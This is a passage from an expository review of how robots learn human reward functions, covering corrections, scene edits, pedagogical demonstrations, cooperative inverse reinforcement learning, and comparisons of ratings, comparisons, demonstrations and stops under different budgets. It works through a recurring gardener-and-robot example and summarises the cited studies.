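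FLEX also ignores anything a correction implies about weights. It uses "Stay even further away from the laptop" only to identify which features matter, so it discards the request for more distance. Given "A flower bed is as bad as five more minutes", it would learn only that flower beds and minutes matter, and would still have to infer the ratio between them from the demonstrations.

### Editing the scene

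When a person corrects a robot's path, several features usually change at once. For example, pushing the robot from route C to route A spares one flower bed but adds four minutes. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) propose keeping the robot's movement fixed and letting the person change the scene until that movement becomes acceptable.

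Suppose the flowers on route C grow in a movable planter. The gardener lifts it off the path and lets the robot go through. The features change from (0, 1, 2) to (0, 0, 2), and the gardener prefers the second, so

f ≥ 0

whatever the costs of mud and minutes. A robot without a feature for flower beds would find that mud and minutes were the same before and after, so it could explain the edit only with a feature it lacked. The edit does not show how many minutes the flowers are worth. Ngui and colleagues suggest that a person could reveal this by moving an object only just far enough to make the movement acceptable, but they leave that for future work.

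The FERRET method extends FERL's traces to moving objects. One version describes each object by its type, its attributes and its position relative to the robot's hand, so moving a laptop away from the hand has the same effect as moving the hand away from the laptop. Two other versions use a graph of the scene, which can also represent relations between objects.

In the clearest test, a cup sat beside a laptop that the robot had to avoid. When the researchers moved the arm away from both, every model learned to avoid the area around the two objects rather than the laptop alone. When they moved the laptop instead, the version based on relative positions learned a feature close to the true one. The graph versions learned to avoid too wide an area, and FERL did not connect the feature with the laptop.

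In another test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. The researchers added traces with a closed cup, along which the feature should stay constant. The graph versions made almost no error for the closed cup. FERL has no information about whether a cup is open, so it learned the same feature for both cups.

Ngui and colleagues produced all the traces themselves and plan a study of how people choose between correcting the robot and correcting the scene. They also specified the objects' attributes by hand. If the robot's camera cannot distinguish flowers from grass, the gardener will have to give it a better sensor before moving the planter can teach it about flowers.

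## Teachers who choose signals in order to inform

So far, the robot has mostly assumed that the gardener would take the same walk with nobody watching. But a gardener who knows the robot is learning may choose a walk for what the robot will infer from it. The robot can then learn more from the same walk, because a gardener who wanted to convey something else would have walked differently.

Suppose the robot watches the gardener in a third garden, where a dry path and a path with one metre of mud both take three minutes. The robot knows that each minute lowers the reward by 1, and it thinks each metre of mud is equally likely to lower the reward by 2 or not at all. The gardener never makes mistakes and picks at random between equally good paths.

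The gardener takes the dry path. Someone who did not mind mud would take it half the time, so the choice is only weak evidence that the gardener dislikes mud. But someone who did not mind mud and wanted the robot to know it would probably walk through the mud, so the choice is stronger evidence if the gardener is teaching.

### From a literal to a pragmatic learner

The standard model has three steps. A literal learner treats the demonstration d as ordinary behaviour and applies Bayes' rule:

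P_literal(w | d) ∝ P(d | w)·P(w)

A teacher favours demonstrations that make the literal learner believe in the true weights:

P_teach(d | w) ∝ P_literal(w | d)^α

The number α measures how strongly the teacher prefers informative demonstrations. At α = 0 the teacher picks at random, and as α grows the teacher almost always picks the most convincing one. Finally, a pragmatic learner assumes that it is watching such a teacher and applies Bayes' rule to the teacher's choices:

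P_pragmatic(w | d) ∝ P_teach(d | w)·P(w)

The table works through the third garden with α = 1.

| | If mud costs 2 | If mud costs 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an ordinary gardener takes the dry path | 100% | 50% |
| Literal robot's belief after a dry walk | 67% | 33% |
| Chance that a teaching gardener takes the dry path | 100% | 25% |
| Pragmatic robot's belief after a dry walk | 80% | 20% |

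If mud costs nothing, the literal robot gives the truth a probability of 33% after a dry walk and 100% after a muddy one. A teaching gardener chooses between the paths in that 1 to 3 ratio, which is why she takes the dry one 25% of the time. After a dry walk, the pragmatic robot is therefore 80% sure that mud costs 2. Another round of the same reasoning would raise this to 86%. With a very large α, a single round makes the robot nearly certain.

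This teacher changes the path it demonstrates, unlike SCOT, which chose where to start otherwise ordinary demonstrations. The same recursion works when the teacher gives instructions or descriptions instead of demonstrations.

### How people show a task

In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues applied the model to whole paths to test whether people teach this way. The model lists the paths an ordinary agent might plausibly take under any candidate reward, computes what an observer would infer from each, and gives more probability to the paths that point to the true reward.

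In the first experiment, 59 people moved through a grid with three possible goals. Some only had to reach a stated goal. The others had to show a partner where it was, for a bonus that depended on how well the partner did. One goal was up and to the right. The model predicts that a teacher will go up first, because going right first also leads towards a goal in the lower right corner. Two of the three goals had a more informative path of this kind. Although either path reveals the goal by ending there, people who were showing took the more informative one on an average of 1.82 trials out of 3, compared with 1.05 for people who were just doing the task. People who were showing also swerved more on the way to the third goal, which the model did not predict.

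In the second experiment, the reward depended on a feature of each tile, its colour. White tiles were neutral, reaching the yellow tile earned 10 points, and orange, purple and cyan tiles were each either safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2), which gives eight possible reward functions. After some practice, 58 participants learned which colours were safe and crossed the grid once for each reward function. Half played only for points. The other half also knew that someone would learn from watching them and apply this to a different grid, and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus.

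| Average behaviour | Doing | Showing |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of coloured tiles after reaching the first one | 82% | 87% |
| Returns to a tile already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

People who were showing took detours across several safe colours, stayed on them even when white tiles were available, and looped back and forth between them. They earned as many points as people who were just doing the task, since extra steps carried no penalty. The teaching model fitted their behaviour better than a model of ordinary planning, even when the ordinary model allowed for more random behaviour. The ordinary model was the better fit for people who were just doing the task.

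Ho and colleagues then gave the paths to the maximum likelihood algorithm that Vroman used, which does not account for teaching. Its estimates were closer to the true weights when people were showing than when they were doing, and the same was true of paths generated by the two models. However, the researchers allowed only the goal tile to have a positive weight. Without that restriction, the algorithm might have inferred from the loops over orange tiles that orange was rewarding, much as the robot inferred that the gardener enjoyed the long walks.

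A follow-up with human learners gives a better estimate of the benefit. In *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018) gave new participants the 464 recorded paths and asked them to judge whether each colour was safe. The odds of a correct judgement were 1.5 times as high when the demonstrator had been showing. Telling participants that the demonstrator was trying to teach them multiplied the odds by another 1.14. Most of the gain therefore came from what the teacher did, which can also help a literal learner.

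The follow-up also improved the model of the teacher, who now balances teaching against the task itself. At each step, the teacher receives

R(s, a, s′) + κ·(increase in the observer's belief in the true reward)

where κ sets how much teaching matters. This explains the loops, since returning to a safe tile can convince the observer a little more each time.

### Giving up reward in order to teach

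In the third garden, a gardener who does not mind mud can teach without performing worse, because both paths are equally good for them. Often, though, the most informative demonstration is not the best performance. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this as a game between a person and a robot. Both players see the state of the world and each other's actions, and both receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The robot works to increase the person's reward without adopting the person's desires. If it learns that someone wants coffee in the morning, it should fetch coffee, not want some itself. Both players get more reward when the robot is better informed, so the person has a reason to teach and the robot to learn, without the designer adding either as a separate goal.

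In one example, a person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A person who considers only their own two items makes two of the more valuable kind, and makes one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5.

Suppose θ is 0.49. If the person makes two staples, they are worth 1.02, but a robot that expects ordinary behaviour would conclude that θ is somewhere below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each item, the pair is worth 1, but the robot would then make 50 of each, worth 50. The person therefore gives up 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Counting both the person's items and the robot's, the choice is between 92 items of one kind and 51 of each, so the person does best to make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92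 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when a robot expects expert behaviour from a human, such behaviour is not always the human's best response. They conclude that designers should expect experienced users to break the assumption of expert behaviour that ordinary IRL relies on.

For linear rewards, they give an approximate rule for choosing a demonstration ζ:

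maximise w*·φ(ζ) − η·‖φ* − φ(ζ)‖²

Here φ* lists the feature counts the robot would expect from someone with weights w*, and η sets how much reward the teacher will give up to match them. A robot that infers weights by matching feature counts should then end up with weights close to w*.

They tested the rule in simulation with maximum entropy IRL as the learner, using 500 random reward functions with three features and 500 with ten. In one example, the expert went straight to the place with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little else, while the teacher visited both high-reward areas. Across all the tests, teaching lowered regret and made the inferred rewards more accurate. Regret was lowest when the robot modeled the person as moderately reliable. When it modeled the person as nearly perfect, many reward functions predicted the same path, so the teacher had no way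 to signal which was right.

Finding the best pair of strategies takes a lot of computation. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced it by an exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which let them solve larger games. In those games, the person taught, the robot interpreted the person's actions as teaching, and the person received more reward.

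### When the gardener is not teaching

A robot that assumes a person is teaching it can draw false conclusions from ordinary behaviour. A gardener who does not mind mud and is not thinking about the robot takes the dry path half the time, and each time the pragmatic robot assigns an 80% probability to mud having a penalty of 2.

Suppose the robot sees one walk in the third garden and must then choose between crossing a metre of mud and taking a dry detour that adds 1.5 minutes. If the walk it saw was dry, the literal robot's average estimate of the mud penalty is 1.33, so it crosses the mud, while the pragmatic robot's is 1.6, so it takes the detour. The table gives the average regret when the two mud penalties are equally likely.

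| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gardener | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Teaching gardener | 0.25 | 0.19 |

The worst combination is a pragmatic robot with a gardener who is not teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that this combination can never beat the opposite mismatch, a literal robot with a teacher, in any game in which both players receive the same payoff. If U is the payoff for each pair, with the person first, then

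U(teaching, pragmatic) ≥ U(teaching, literal) ≥ U(ordinary, literal) ≥ U(ordinary, pragmatic)

Each step of the proof takes one line. The first inequality holds because the pragmatic robot is by definition the best response to a teacher. The second holds because teaching a literal robot works at least as well as ignoring it, and the third because the literal robot is the best response to ordinary behaviour. The teacher can be imperfect, provided they are at least as helpful as someone who is not teaching.

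However, the theorem ranks outcomes, and part of the difference between the two mismatches is that a teacher is more helpful. A robot cannot choose its gardener, so it also has to consider how likely the gardener is to be teaching. With the numbers in the table, the pragmatic robot does better on average only if that probability is above two thirds.

Milli and Dragan then tested how well both robots could use the paths from the tile world to guess which of the eight reward functions was the true one. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were showing. With people who were showing, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic robot, but the difference was not significant. In simulations where the teachers followed the model exactly, the pragmatic robot had done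 better.

One reason is that people vary. The teaching model better described only 70% of the people who were asked to teach, whereas the ordinary model better described 89.7% of those who were not. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% taught and 30% did not, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's barely changed. That drop is too small to explain the result with real people, since the pragmatic robot would still have been more accurate. They conclude that people also depart from the teaching model in ways nobody has identified, and that the literal robot is less affected by those departures.

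A model that mixed teaching with ordinary behaviour predicted people's actions far better than a model of either alone, but it did not make the pragmatic robot more accurate. Milli and Dragan explain how this can happen with an example of nine observations, each with one of two hidden causes. One model makes the observations four times as probable as the other, but it gives the correct set of causes a probability of only 12.5%, compared with 14.8% for the other. The first model's advantage comes from observations whose cause is already obvious, and it does worse on the ambiguous ones. A robot that predicts the gardener's walks better may therefore be worse at inferring the weights.

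Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier for people to teach instead of giving them more elaborate assumptions about their teachers.

### Replies to the objection

A robot can start out unsure whether the gardener is teaching and judge this from the demonstration. In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) reanalysed the tile-world paths with three observers: a literal one, a pragmatic one, and one that was unsure whether the demonstrator was teaching. All three learned more from demonstrators who had been asked to teach, and the unsure observer also gave a higher probability to teaching for those demonstrators.

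In the third garden, a robot that thinks teaching and ordinary behaviour equally likely would be 73% sure after a dry walk that mud costs 2. Its estimate for the metre of mud would be 1.45, which is less than the 1.5 minutes the detour takes, so it would not take the detour. It would do so only if its initial belief in teaching were above two thirds, which is also when the pragmatic assumption is worth making. Mixing the two models of the gardener works if both are right, but Milli and Dragan's results show that it may not help when they are wrong.

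Human observers seem to handle uncertainty about whether a demonstrator is teaching better than the pragmatic robot does. In the experiment with the 464 paths, telling people that the demonstrator was teaching made them more accurate overall, and Ho and colleagues found no significant sign that this improvement depended on whether the demonstrator really was teaching.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, answer the objection more directly by showing what a literal robot cannot learn. Suppose an action is optimal under the true reward and also under a rival reward. There are k equally good actions under the true reward, and they are among m equally good ones under the rival. If the robot starts with belief b in the true reward and expects nearly perfect behaviour, its belief after seeing the action is at most

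m·b / (m·b + k·(1 − b))

In the third garden, if mud does carry a penalty of 2, k is 1 and m is 2. If the literal robot starts with a 50% belief in that penalty, it can reach only 67%. If it had started at 25%, the dry walk would have raised its belief to 40%, and it would still have been more likely, by the robot's estimate, that mud carries no penalty.

In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's main example, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks, and the robot does not know which of two shapes the person wants. If a literal robot starts out more than two thirds sure of the wrong shape, nothing the person does on the next turn can stop it from completing that shape. A pragmatic robot recognises that the person would have placed the block differently if they had wanted the other shape. For games in which each goal can have its own distinctive action, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that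 the pragmatic robot can identify the goal after a single action, and that further rounds of reasoning about each other bring no improvement.

They argue that pragmatic robots respond more to what people do, even when the model of the person is inaccurate, and that this gives people more control. The argument is strong if the robot has to act after seeing one action and the person can adapt to the robot. It is weaker if the robot can wait, because a second dry walk takes the literal robot from 67% to 80%, and a third to 89%. Greater responsiveness is also a disadvantage when the person did not intend a signal, as with the detours in the third garden.

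### How far a wrong model can mislead

Assuming the wrong intent is one of many ways a robot can misunderstand its teacher, and researchers disagree about how much damage such errors do. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a small error in the model of the teacher, if chosen to be as harmful as possible, can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. They also show that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, so a more accurate model gives a tighter bound on the reward error.

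The robot may get no warning that its model is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that when the person does not follow the assumed decision rule, the method still returns a well-defined reward, but it may not be the person's. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes reward inference as potentially very brittle and proposes avoiding a fixed model of behaviour. The learner first sees how people behave in tasks whose rewards it knows, and uses these examples to learn to infer rewards directly from behaviour. If the gardener was teaching in those tasks, the learner could learn to account for that without a separate theory of teaching, but it would then rely on the gardener to keep teaching later.

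Sometimes a robot misjudges a person's choices because it doesn't know what the person knew. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük et al., 2026) studies records that lack information the person had at the time, a common problem in healthcare. Good decisions then look poor, and the inferred reward can be misleading. The paper's method looks for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the decisions optimal. If the gardener avoided a path because of a wasps' nest that the robot's camera missed, the robot could consider whether it had missed something before concluding that the gardener likes long walks.

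Two recent papers find milder effects. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, published in November 2026, shows that a wrong rationality parameter only rescales the inferred reward when no weight is fixed in advance, as one was in the home garden. It also proves that a reward learned from people who are slightly mistaken about the task transfers to new environments about as well as their own mistaken goal would, apart from the usual estimation error.

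*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) considers a demonstrator who is still finding out which option gives the highest reward. If the observer is wrong about the demonstrator's initial beliefs, its errors are largest early on and generally shrink as it sees more choices. The error of mistaking ordinary behavior for teaching can shrink in the same way. An ordinary gardener who does not mind mud has a seven in eight chance of taking the muddy path at least once in three walks, and one muddy walk is enough to correct the pragmatic robot. But if all three walks are dry, the robot will be more than 98% sure that the gardener minds mud.

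## The signals compared under equal budgets

We can compare the signals exactly in the garden. The table shows what the robot knows about the three costs after different inputs from a perfectly reliable gardener, and which choices it can then make correctly. In the second garden, the choice between one metre of mud and four extra minutes depends on whether m is above 4t. In the neighbouring garden, the choice between a flower bed and 4.5 extra minutes depends on whether f is above 4.5t.

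| Input | What the robot knows | Home garden | Second garden | Neighbouring garden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One comparison: "A is better than B" | m ≥ 1.5t | Open | Open | Open |
| One demonstration: walks A | m ≥ 1.5t and f ≥ 4t | Settled | Open | Open |
| Three ratings, one per route | m = 2, f = 5, t = 1 | Settled | Settled | Settled |
| One statement: "A flower bed is as bad as five more minutes" | f = 5t, both positive | Open | Open | Settled |

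### Equations and inequalities

The three costs define a point in space. Each independent equation removes a dimension, so one rating leaves a plane, two leave a line and three leave a point. The statement about flower beds leaves half a plane.

An inequality only removes part of the feasible set. If the robot knows nothing about the signs of the costs, the comparison rules out half of the directions in which the weights could point. The walk rules out about 60%, since its second inequality overlaps heavily with the first and rules out only another 10% or so. Even if the gardener adds many more inequalities, the set will usually still have three dimensions.

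Ties are an exception. The gardener likes B and C equally, so if the robot accepts "neither is better" as an answer, that comparison gives 2m + 3t = f + 2t, or f = 2m + t. Together with the statement that f = 5t, this implies m = 2t, so two short answers determine both ratios.

An inequality can be more useful than an equation for the choice at hand. Here, the inequality from the walk is enough to choose the route at home, but the equation from the statement is not.

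### How noise narrows the gap

If the gardener's ratings contain errors, a rating makes weights near a plane more likely without strictly ruling out the rest. Similarly, if the gardener sometimes prefers the worse route, a comparison makes weights on one side of a boundary more likely but doesn't strictly rule out those on the other.

If the gardener is perfectly reliable, three ratings give both ratios exactly, while the minimum number of comparisons rises from 14 to 20 if both ratios must be estimated ten times as precisely. With σ = 1 and β = 1, 24 ratings were about as good as 41 comparisons, and ten times the accuracy would take about a hundred times as many ratings or comparisons.

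Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, prove a similar result for d items that each have their own unknown value. Given n answers, spread evenly, the average squared error per item for the best possible method is

ratings: dσ²/n
comparisons: between 0.0008κ·dσ²/n and (5/κ²)·dσ²/n

Here σ is the noise in each signal, and κ is again p(1 − p) for the widest possible gap between two items. Both errors fall in proportion to 1/n, so once n is large, which signal is better depends on how noisy each one is, not on the budget. However, the two bounds for comparisons differ by a factor of at least 400,000, so the theorem cannot show how much less noisy comparisons must be to give the smaller error. Shah and colleagues recommend collecting a few answers of each kind and measuring the noise.

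They also tested people on seven tasks, with 100 participants in each. Each participant either gave numbers or compared items in pairs. In every task, the direct comparisons had fewer errors than the orderings derived from the numbers. Exact numbers would give the correct ordering, so people's numbers evidently contain errors that their comparisons do not. The table shows three of the tasks. The last two columns give the error after the researchers combined five people's answers.

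| Task | Wrong order, comparisons | Wrong order, numbers | Final error, comparisons | Final error, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 0.36 | 0.35 |

Comparisons gave a better final estimate than numbers when the comparisons were much less noisy, but numbers were slightly better when the noise was similar. Most of the tasks were about facts, not preferences, so they do not show how noisy a gardener's ratings would be.

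### Five queries or unlimited queries

Larian and colleagues compared four signals in a small grid with two kinds of cell. They measured the share of possible weights that remained feasible, first after five random queries of one type and then after every possible query of that type. A rank of 1 means the smallest feasible set.

| Signal | What one query compares | Rank after five queries | Rank with unlimited queries |
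|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Any two paths | 2 | 1 |
| Correction | The robot's path with a better one from the same start | 3 | 2 |
| Demonstration | The best path with every alternative from the same start | 1 | 3 |
| Emergency stop | A path cut short with the same path continued | 4 | 4 |

With five queries, demonstrations do best because each one supplies many inequalities. In a garden with twenty routes, one demonstrated walk gives 19 inequalities, while a comparison gives one.

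With unlimited queries, the number of inequalities per query no longer matters, and the ranking of the signals depends on which pairs each can cover. The twenty routes form 190 pairs. Optimal demonstrations cover the 19 pairs that include the best route but give no direct information about the other 171, such as which of two bad routes is worse. Comparisons can cover all 190 pairs.

Emergency stops can teach the robot the least. Suppose the robot is halfway along route C, with the flower bed just ahead, and the gardener stops it. In the model, the stopped robot stands still for the remaining minute. The stopped and completed paths both take two minutes, but only the completed one crosses the bed, so the robot learns that f ≥ 0. However often the gardener stops it on route C, the robot learns nothing about mud, because that route has no mud.

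### Are comparisons always stronger?

Larian and colleagues state that unlimited comparisons leave a strictly smaller feasible set than unlimited demonstrations. Their proof has two steps:

1. Every inequality from a demonstration says that one path is at least as good as another. A comparison of those two paths would give the same inequality, so any weights that satisfy all the comparisons also satisfy all the demonstrations.
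2. Take two paths that are both worse than the best, one better than the other. Demonstrations do not compare them, so some weights fit every demonstration but put the two in the wrong order. A comparison rules those weights out.

The first step always holds, but the second can fail. If the garden has only routes A and B, a walk along A and the statement "A is better than B" both give m ≥ 1.5t. There is no other pair to compare, so the two feasible sets are identical.

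The home garden is also an exception if the gardener can report only strict preferences. The walk along A leaves only routes B and C uncompared, and the gardener likes them equally. If route C took three minutes instead of two, it would score −8 and the gardener would prefer B to C. That comparison would give f ≥ 2m, which no optimal walk in this garden would show. It would also give the robot its first upper limit on the penalty for mud, at half the penalty for a flower bed.

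Larian and colleagues exclude such exceptions by assuming, in their appendix, that there is at least one comparison that the other signal's inequalities do not already imply. The same caveat applies to corrections, which can compare any two paths from the same start. Every route in the home garden starts at the gate, so unlimited corrections and unlimited comparisons are equally informative there. Unlimited comparisons are therefore never worse than the other three signals, and are better when they include a pair whose order the others do not determine.

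Larian and colleagues repeated the test with budgets from one to twenty queries, drawing 100 random sets of queries for each. Comparisons came close to demonstrations at 15 to 20 queries, but demonstrations left the smallest feasible set at every budget, so the experiments also do not show when comparisons overtake demonstrations. With only two features, a single demonstration left a thin wedge of possible weights. In a task with more features, one demonstration might leave more to learn, so the crossover could come at a very different budget.

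### When emergency stops beat comparisons

A signal with less reach can do better on a limited budget if its queries concern the right thing. In the lava worlds where Larian and colleagues tested their teaching method, the true reward weights were −8 for touching lava, −2 for being next to it, −1 for distance from the goal and −0.05 for each step. With randomly drawn queries, emergency stops led to lower regret in new worlds than comparisons did.

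The stops came mostly when the agent was about to enter lava, so they were evidence about the largest weight. Two randomly chosen paths rarely differed in whether they touched lava, so many comparisons revealed nothing about that weight.

This advantage came from the random choice of comparisons. When the teacher chose the queries, teaching the reward took 7.5 worlds on average with comparisons and 12 with stops. In one set of 50 lava worlds, the average regret was still 0.188 after the chosen stops and zero after each of the other three signals.

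The study covers neither ratings nor explanations. All four of its signals give inequalities, so its ranking does not show that comparisons are the strongest signal overall.

### Rewards that are not linear

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compares feedback types without assuming that the reward is linear. The researchers trained neural networks to predict reward from six kinds of simulated feedback: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions, and comparisons of two descriptions. The ten environments included six simulated walking or swimming bodies, a robot arm and three driving tasks. Each network learned from 10,000 pieces of feedback, and the researchers repeated the training with five separate datasets. They then trained an agent on each learned reward and measured how much true reward it earned.

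Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally produced the best agents, although demonstrations did best for the swimmer. In three environments, some signals produced agents as good as the experts that supplied the feedback.

The results do not show that explanations beat the other signals. A program made the descriptions by sorting recorded moments of behaviour into 10,000 groups, averaging the moments in each group, and attaching the group's average true reward. In the garden, this would be like giving an exact number for a typical muddy step, which is closer to a rating than to a reason. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting such descriptions from people would be difficult. The study's ratings were much coarser, since each gave one of ten marks to up to 50 steps at once.

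The method also removed much of the advantage that demonstrations had in the small grid, because the learner compared each demonstration only with random behaviour, not with every alternative. This may help explain why comparisons, not demonstrations, still performed relatively well when the researchers reduced the amount of feedback. That test was somewhat unfair to ratings and descriptions, because the researchers sampled from the full dataset without recalculating the marks or groups.

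The ranking also depended on the measure of success. Rewards learned from demonstrations and corrections correlated less with the true reward than those learned from the other signals did. But in the humanoid environment, an agent trained on demonstrations performed almost as well as the experts. For the four-legged "ant", the learned rewards correlated strongly with the true one, but the agents trained on them did poorly.

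Noise reduced accuracy more for rewards learned from ratings and comparisons than for rewards learned from descriptions. But it is hard to give different signals equal amounts of noise. Metz and colleagues made demonstrations noisier by distorting the recorded positions and actions, which differs from recording a clumsier demonstrator.

### Programs that invent their own signals

None of these comparisons includes language. In *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023) trained pairs of neural networks in which a teacher had to convey a linear reward to a student. Every object had a colour and a shape, and the teacher knew how many points each colour and shape was worth. After being taught, the student saw three new objects and had to pick the most valuable.

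One kind of teacher sent a message of up to ten symbols from a vocabulary of 80. The symbols had no meaning at first, so the teacher and learner had to develop a code in training. The other kind sent two demonstrations, each showing three objects and the one the teacher would pick. The researchers chose these budgets because longer messages or more demonstrations had brought little further improvement.

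Increasing the number of colours and shapes made the task harder. With three of each, students who saw demonstrations did better than students who received messages on reward functions that were not in the training data. With four to six of each, students who received messages did better. Demonstrations became steadily less effective as the task grew, while messages lost little of their effectiveness.

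The number of constraints helps explain the decline. Each demonstration shows that one object is at least as good as each of two others, so two demonstrations give four inequalities. The student must learn six values in the easiest task and twelve in the hardest.

The result for the easiest task may have another cause. With three colours and three shapes, there are only 36 possible reward functions, and the networks trained on about 29 of them. The message-senders did as well as the demonstrators on those but worse on the rest. They may have had too few examples to develop a general code, a problem that people who already share a language would not have.

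Yu and colleagues also varied the teacher's competence by changing how many of the reward functions appeared in training. When the share fell to 5%, students who saw demonstrations did no better than chance, while those who received messages still did well above it. In one such run, the teacher used only two different messages, which is too few to specify exact values for hundreds of reward functions. They could still convey something like "red and blue are good", which is closer to giving a direction than an amount.

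This is weaker evidence about incompetent teachers than it appears. The teacher and student trained together, so reducing the training data also gave the student less practice interpreting the signals.

### What counts as an equal budget

Most of these studies count queries, although a query can be a single click or a long demonstration. Suppose the gardener needs ten seconds to compare two routes. The robot can learn m ≥ 1.5t and f ≥ 4t in either of two ways:

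| Unit | One walk along A | Two comparisons, A with B and A with C |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 1 | 2 |
| Inequalities | 2 | 2 |
| Gardener's time | 6 minutes | 20 seconds |

The walk wins per query, the two are equal per inequality, and the comparisons win easily per minute.

The ranking of ratings and comparisons can also change when the budget is measured in time rather than queries. It takes about 41 comparisons to match 24 ratings, so ratings are more efficient per query. But if a rating takes 20 seconds and a comparison takes 10, the ratings take eight minutes in total and the comparisons just under seven. Comparisons save time whenever each takes less than about 59% as long as a rating.

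Whether real comparisons are that quick depends on the task. In the experiments by Shah and colleagues, people took a median of 84 seconds to complete the comparison version of the distance task and 305 seconds to complete the version with numbers. Part of the difference is probably because the comparison version showed the items in pairs and so required fewer answers. If each item appeared once, people took about 10 seconds to compare two distances and about 19 to give a number. For the pitch of piano notes, both took about 13 seconds, so comparisons would have had no time advantage.

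Even when the unit is fixed, the ranking can change with the size of the budget. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) tested comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and emergency stops under two allocations. The first gave the learner 64 comparisons, one demonstration, 64 ratings or 256 stops. The second gave every signal a budget of 64. The ratings were marks from 1 to 5 with unknown boundaries, so they did not give equations. A score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 is close to optimal.

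| Grid world and budget | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff, unequal | 59 | 80 | 41 | 84 |
| Cliff, equal | 59 | 45 | 62 | 17 |
| Sparse reward, unequal | 80 | 95 | 59 | 90 |
| Sparse reward, equal | 70 | 61 | 65 | 15 |
| Trap, unequal | 78 | 47 | 60 | 46 |
| Trap, equal | 75 | 45 | 59 | 42 |

In the cliff and sparse-reward worlds, stops ranked first or second with 256 examples and last with 64. In the trap world, comparisons ranked first with both budgets.

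The smaller differences mean little. In the cliff world, the score for ratings rose by about 20 points between the two tests, even though the learner had 64 ratings in both. Demonstrations scored lower with the larger budget, although extra data should not lower the score. Baur and colleagues tuned the learner separately for each test, and with equal budgets the standard errors in the cliff world were about 7 to 12 points. In another test in that world, the learner scored 47 from comparisons that were almost random, so part of the score did not come from the feedback.

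A time budget also doesn't measure the teacher's effort. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), people who taught a robot by answering comparisons rated the physical demand at 3.8 on average, while a separate group who guided a robot by hand rated it at 31.7. The researchers found no evidence that the comparisons took more mental effort, but each group had only 12 people.

For a gardener who has to walk to the house anyway, though, letting the robot watch takes no extra time or effort, while answering any question from the robot would take some.

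## Experiments in which people show or tell

People already share a language, whereas the networks that Yu and colleagues trained had to invent one before they could teach with it. Theodore Sumers, a computer scientist at Princeton, and co-authors have run three studies of how people teach rewards. In two, people taught other people by demonstration or by chat. In the other, people chose between telling a learner what to do and telling it what things are worth.

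### A game with two displays

In *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020), pairs of people played a collecting game. The learner steered a cartoon robot around a field of 20 objects, each worth between −10 and 10 points. The objects lay in four clusters, and the learner had eight seconds, enough to visit only one. The learner saw each object's shape and colour but not its value. Circles gained points, squares lost points and triangles were worth nothing, and colour determined how many points a circle or square gained or lost. The most valuable objects, worth 8 to 10 points each, were pink circles for half the players and yellow circles for the rest.

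After each of the ten rounds, the learner saw the total score and the teacher could help. Chat teachers could type anything, with no time limit. Demonstration teachers replayed the same round in eight seconds while the learner watched, and their score did not count. All teachers knew the objects' values, but only some could also see the learner's display. The others knew, for example, that an object was worth 9 but not that the learner saw it as a pink circle.

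| Condition | Pairs or players | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, teacher sees shapes and colours | 42 | 100 |
| Demonstration, teacher sees shapes and colours | 36 | 98 |
| Chat, teacher sees only values | 39 | 59 |
| Demonstration, teacher sees only values | 47 | 105 |
| No teacher, player sees shapes and colours | 55 | 59 |
| No teacher, player sees values | 56 | 168 |

When teacher and learner saw the same things, chat and demonstration worked equally well, each closing a little over a third of the gap between an untaught player and one who could see the values. When teachers could not see the shapes and colours, the score for chat fell by 41 points, making it no better than having no teacher. The score for demonstration rose by 7 points, which is well within the noise.

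In the chat logs, teachers who saw the learner's display named shapes and colours, which together made up 24% of their words, so their advice applied to every later round. Teachers who did not see it had to refer to particular objects, with remarks such as "top left corner is the best", which were out of date as soon as the next round began. A gardener who watches from the window and does not know what the robot can measure is in the same position. The gardener may be right to say "that last path was bad", but the robot cannot tell whether the mud or the flowers made it bad.

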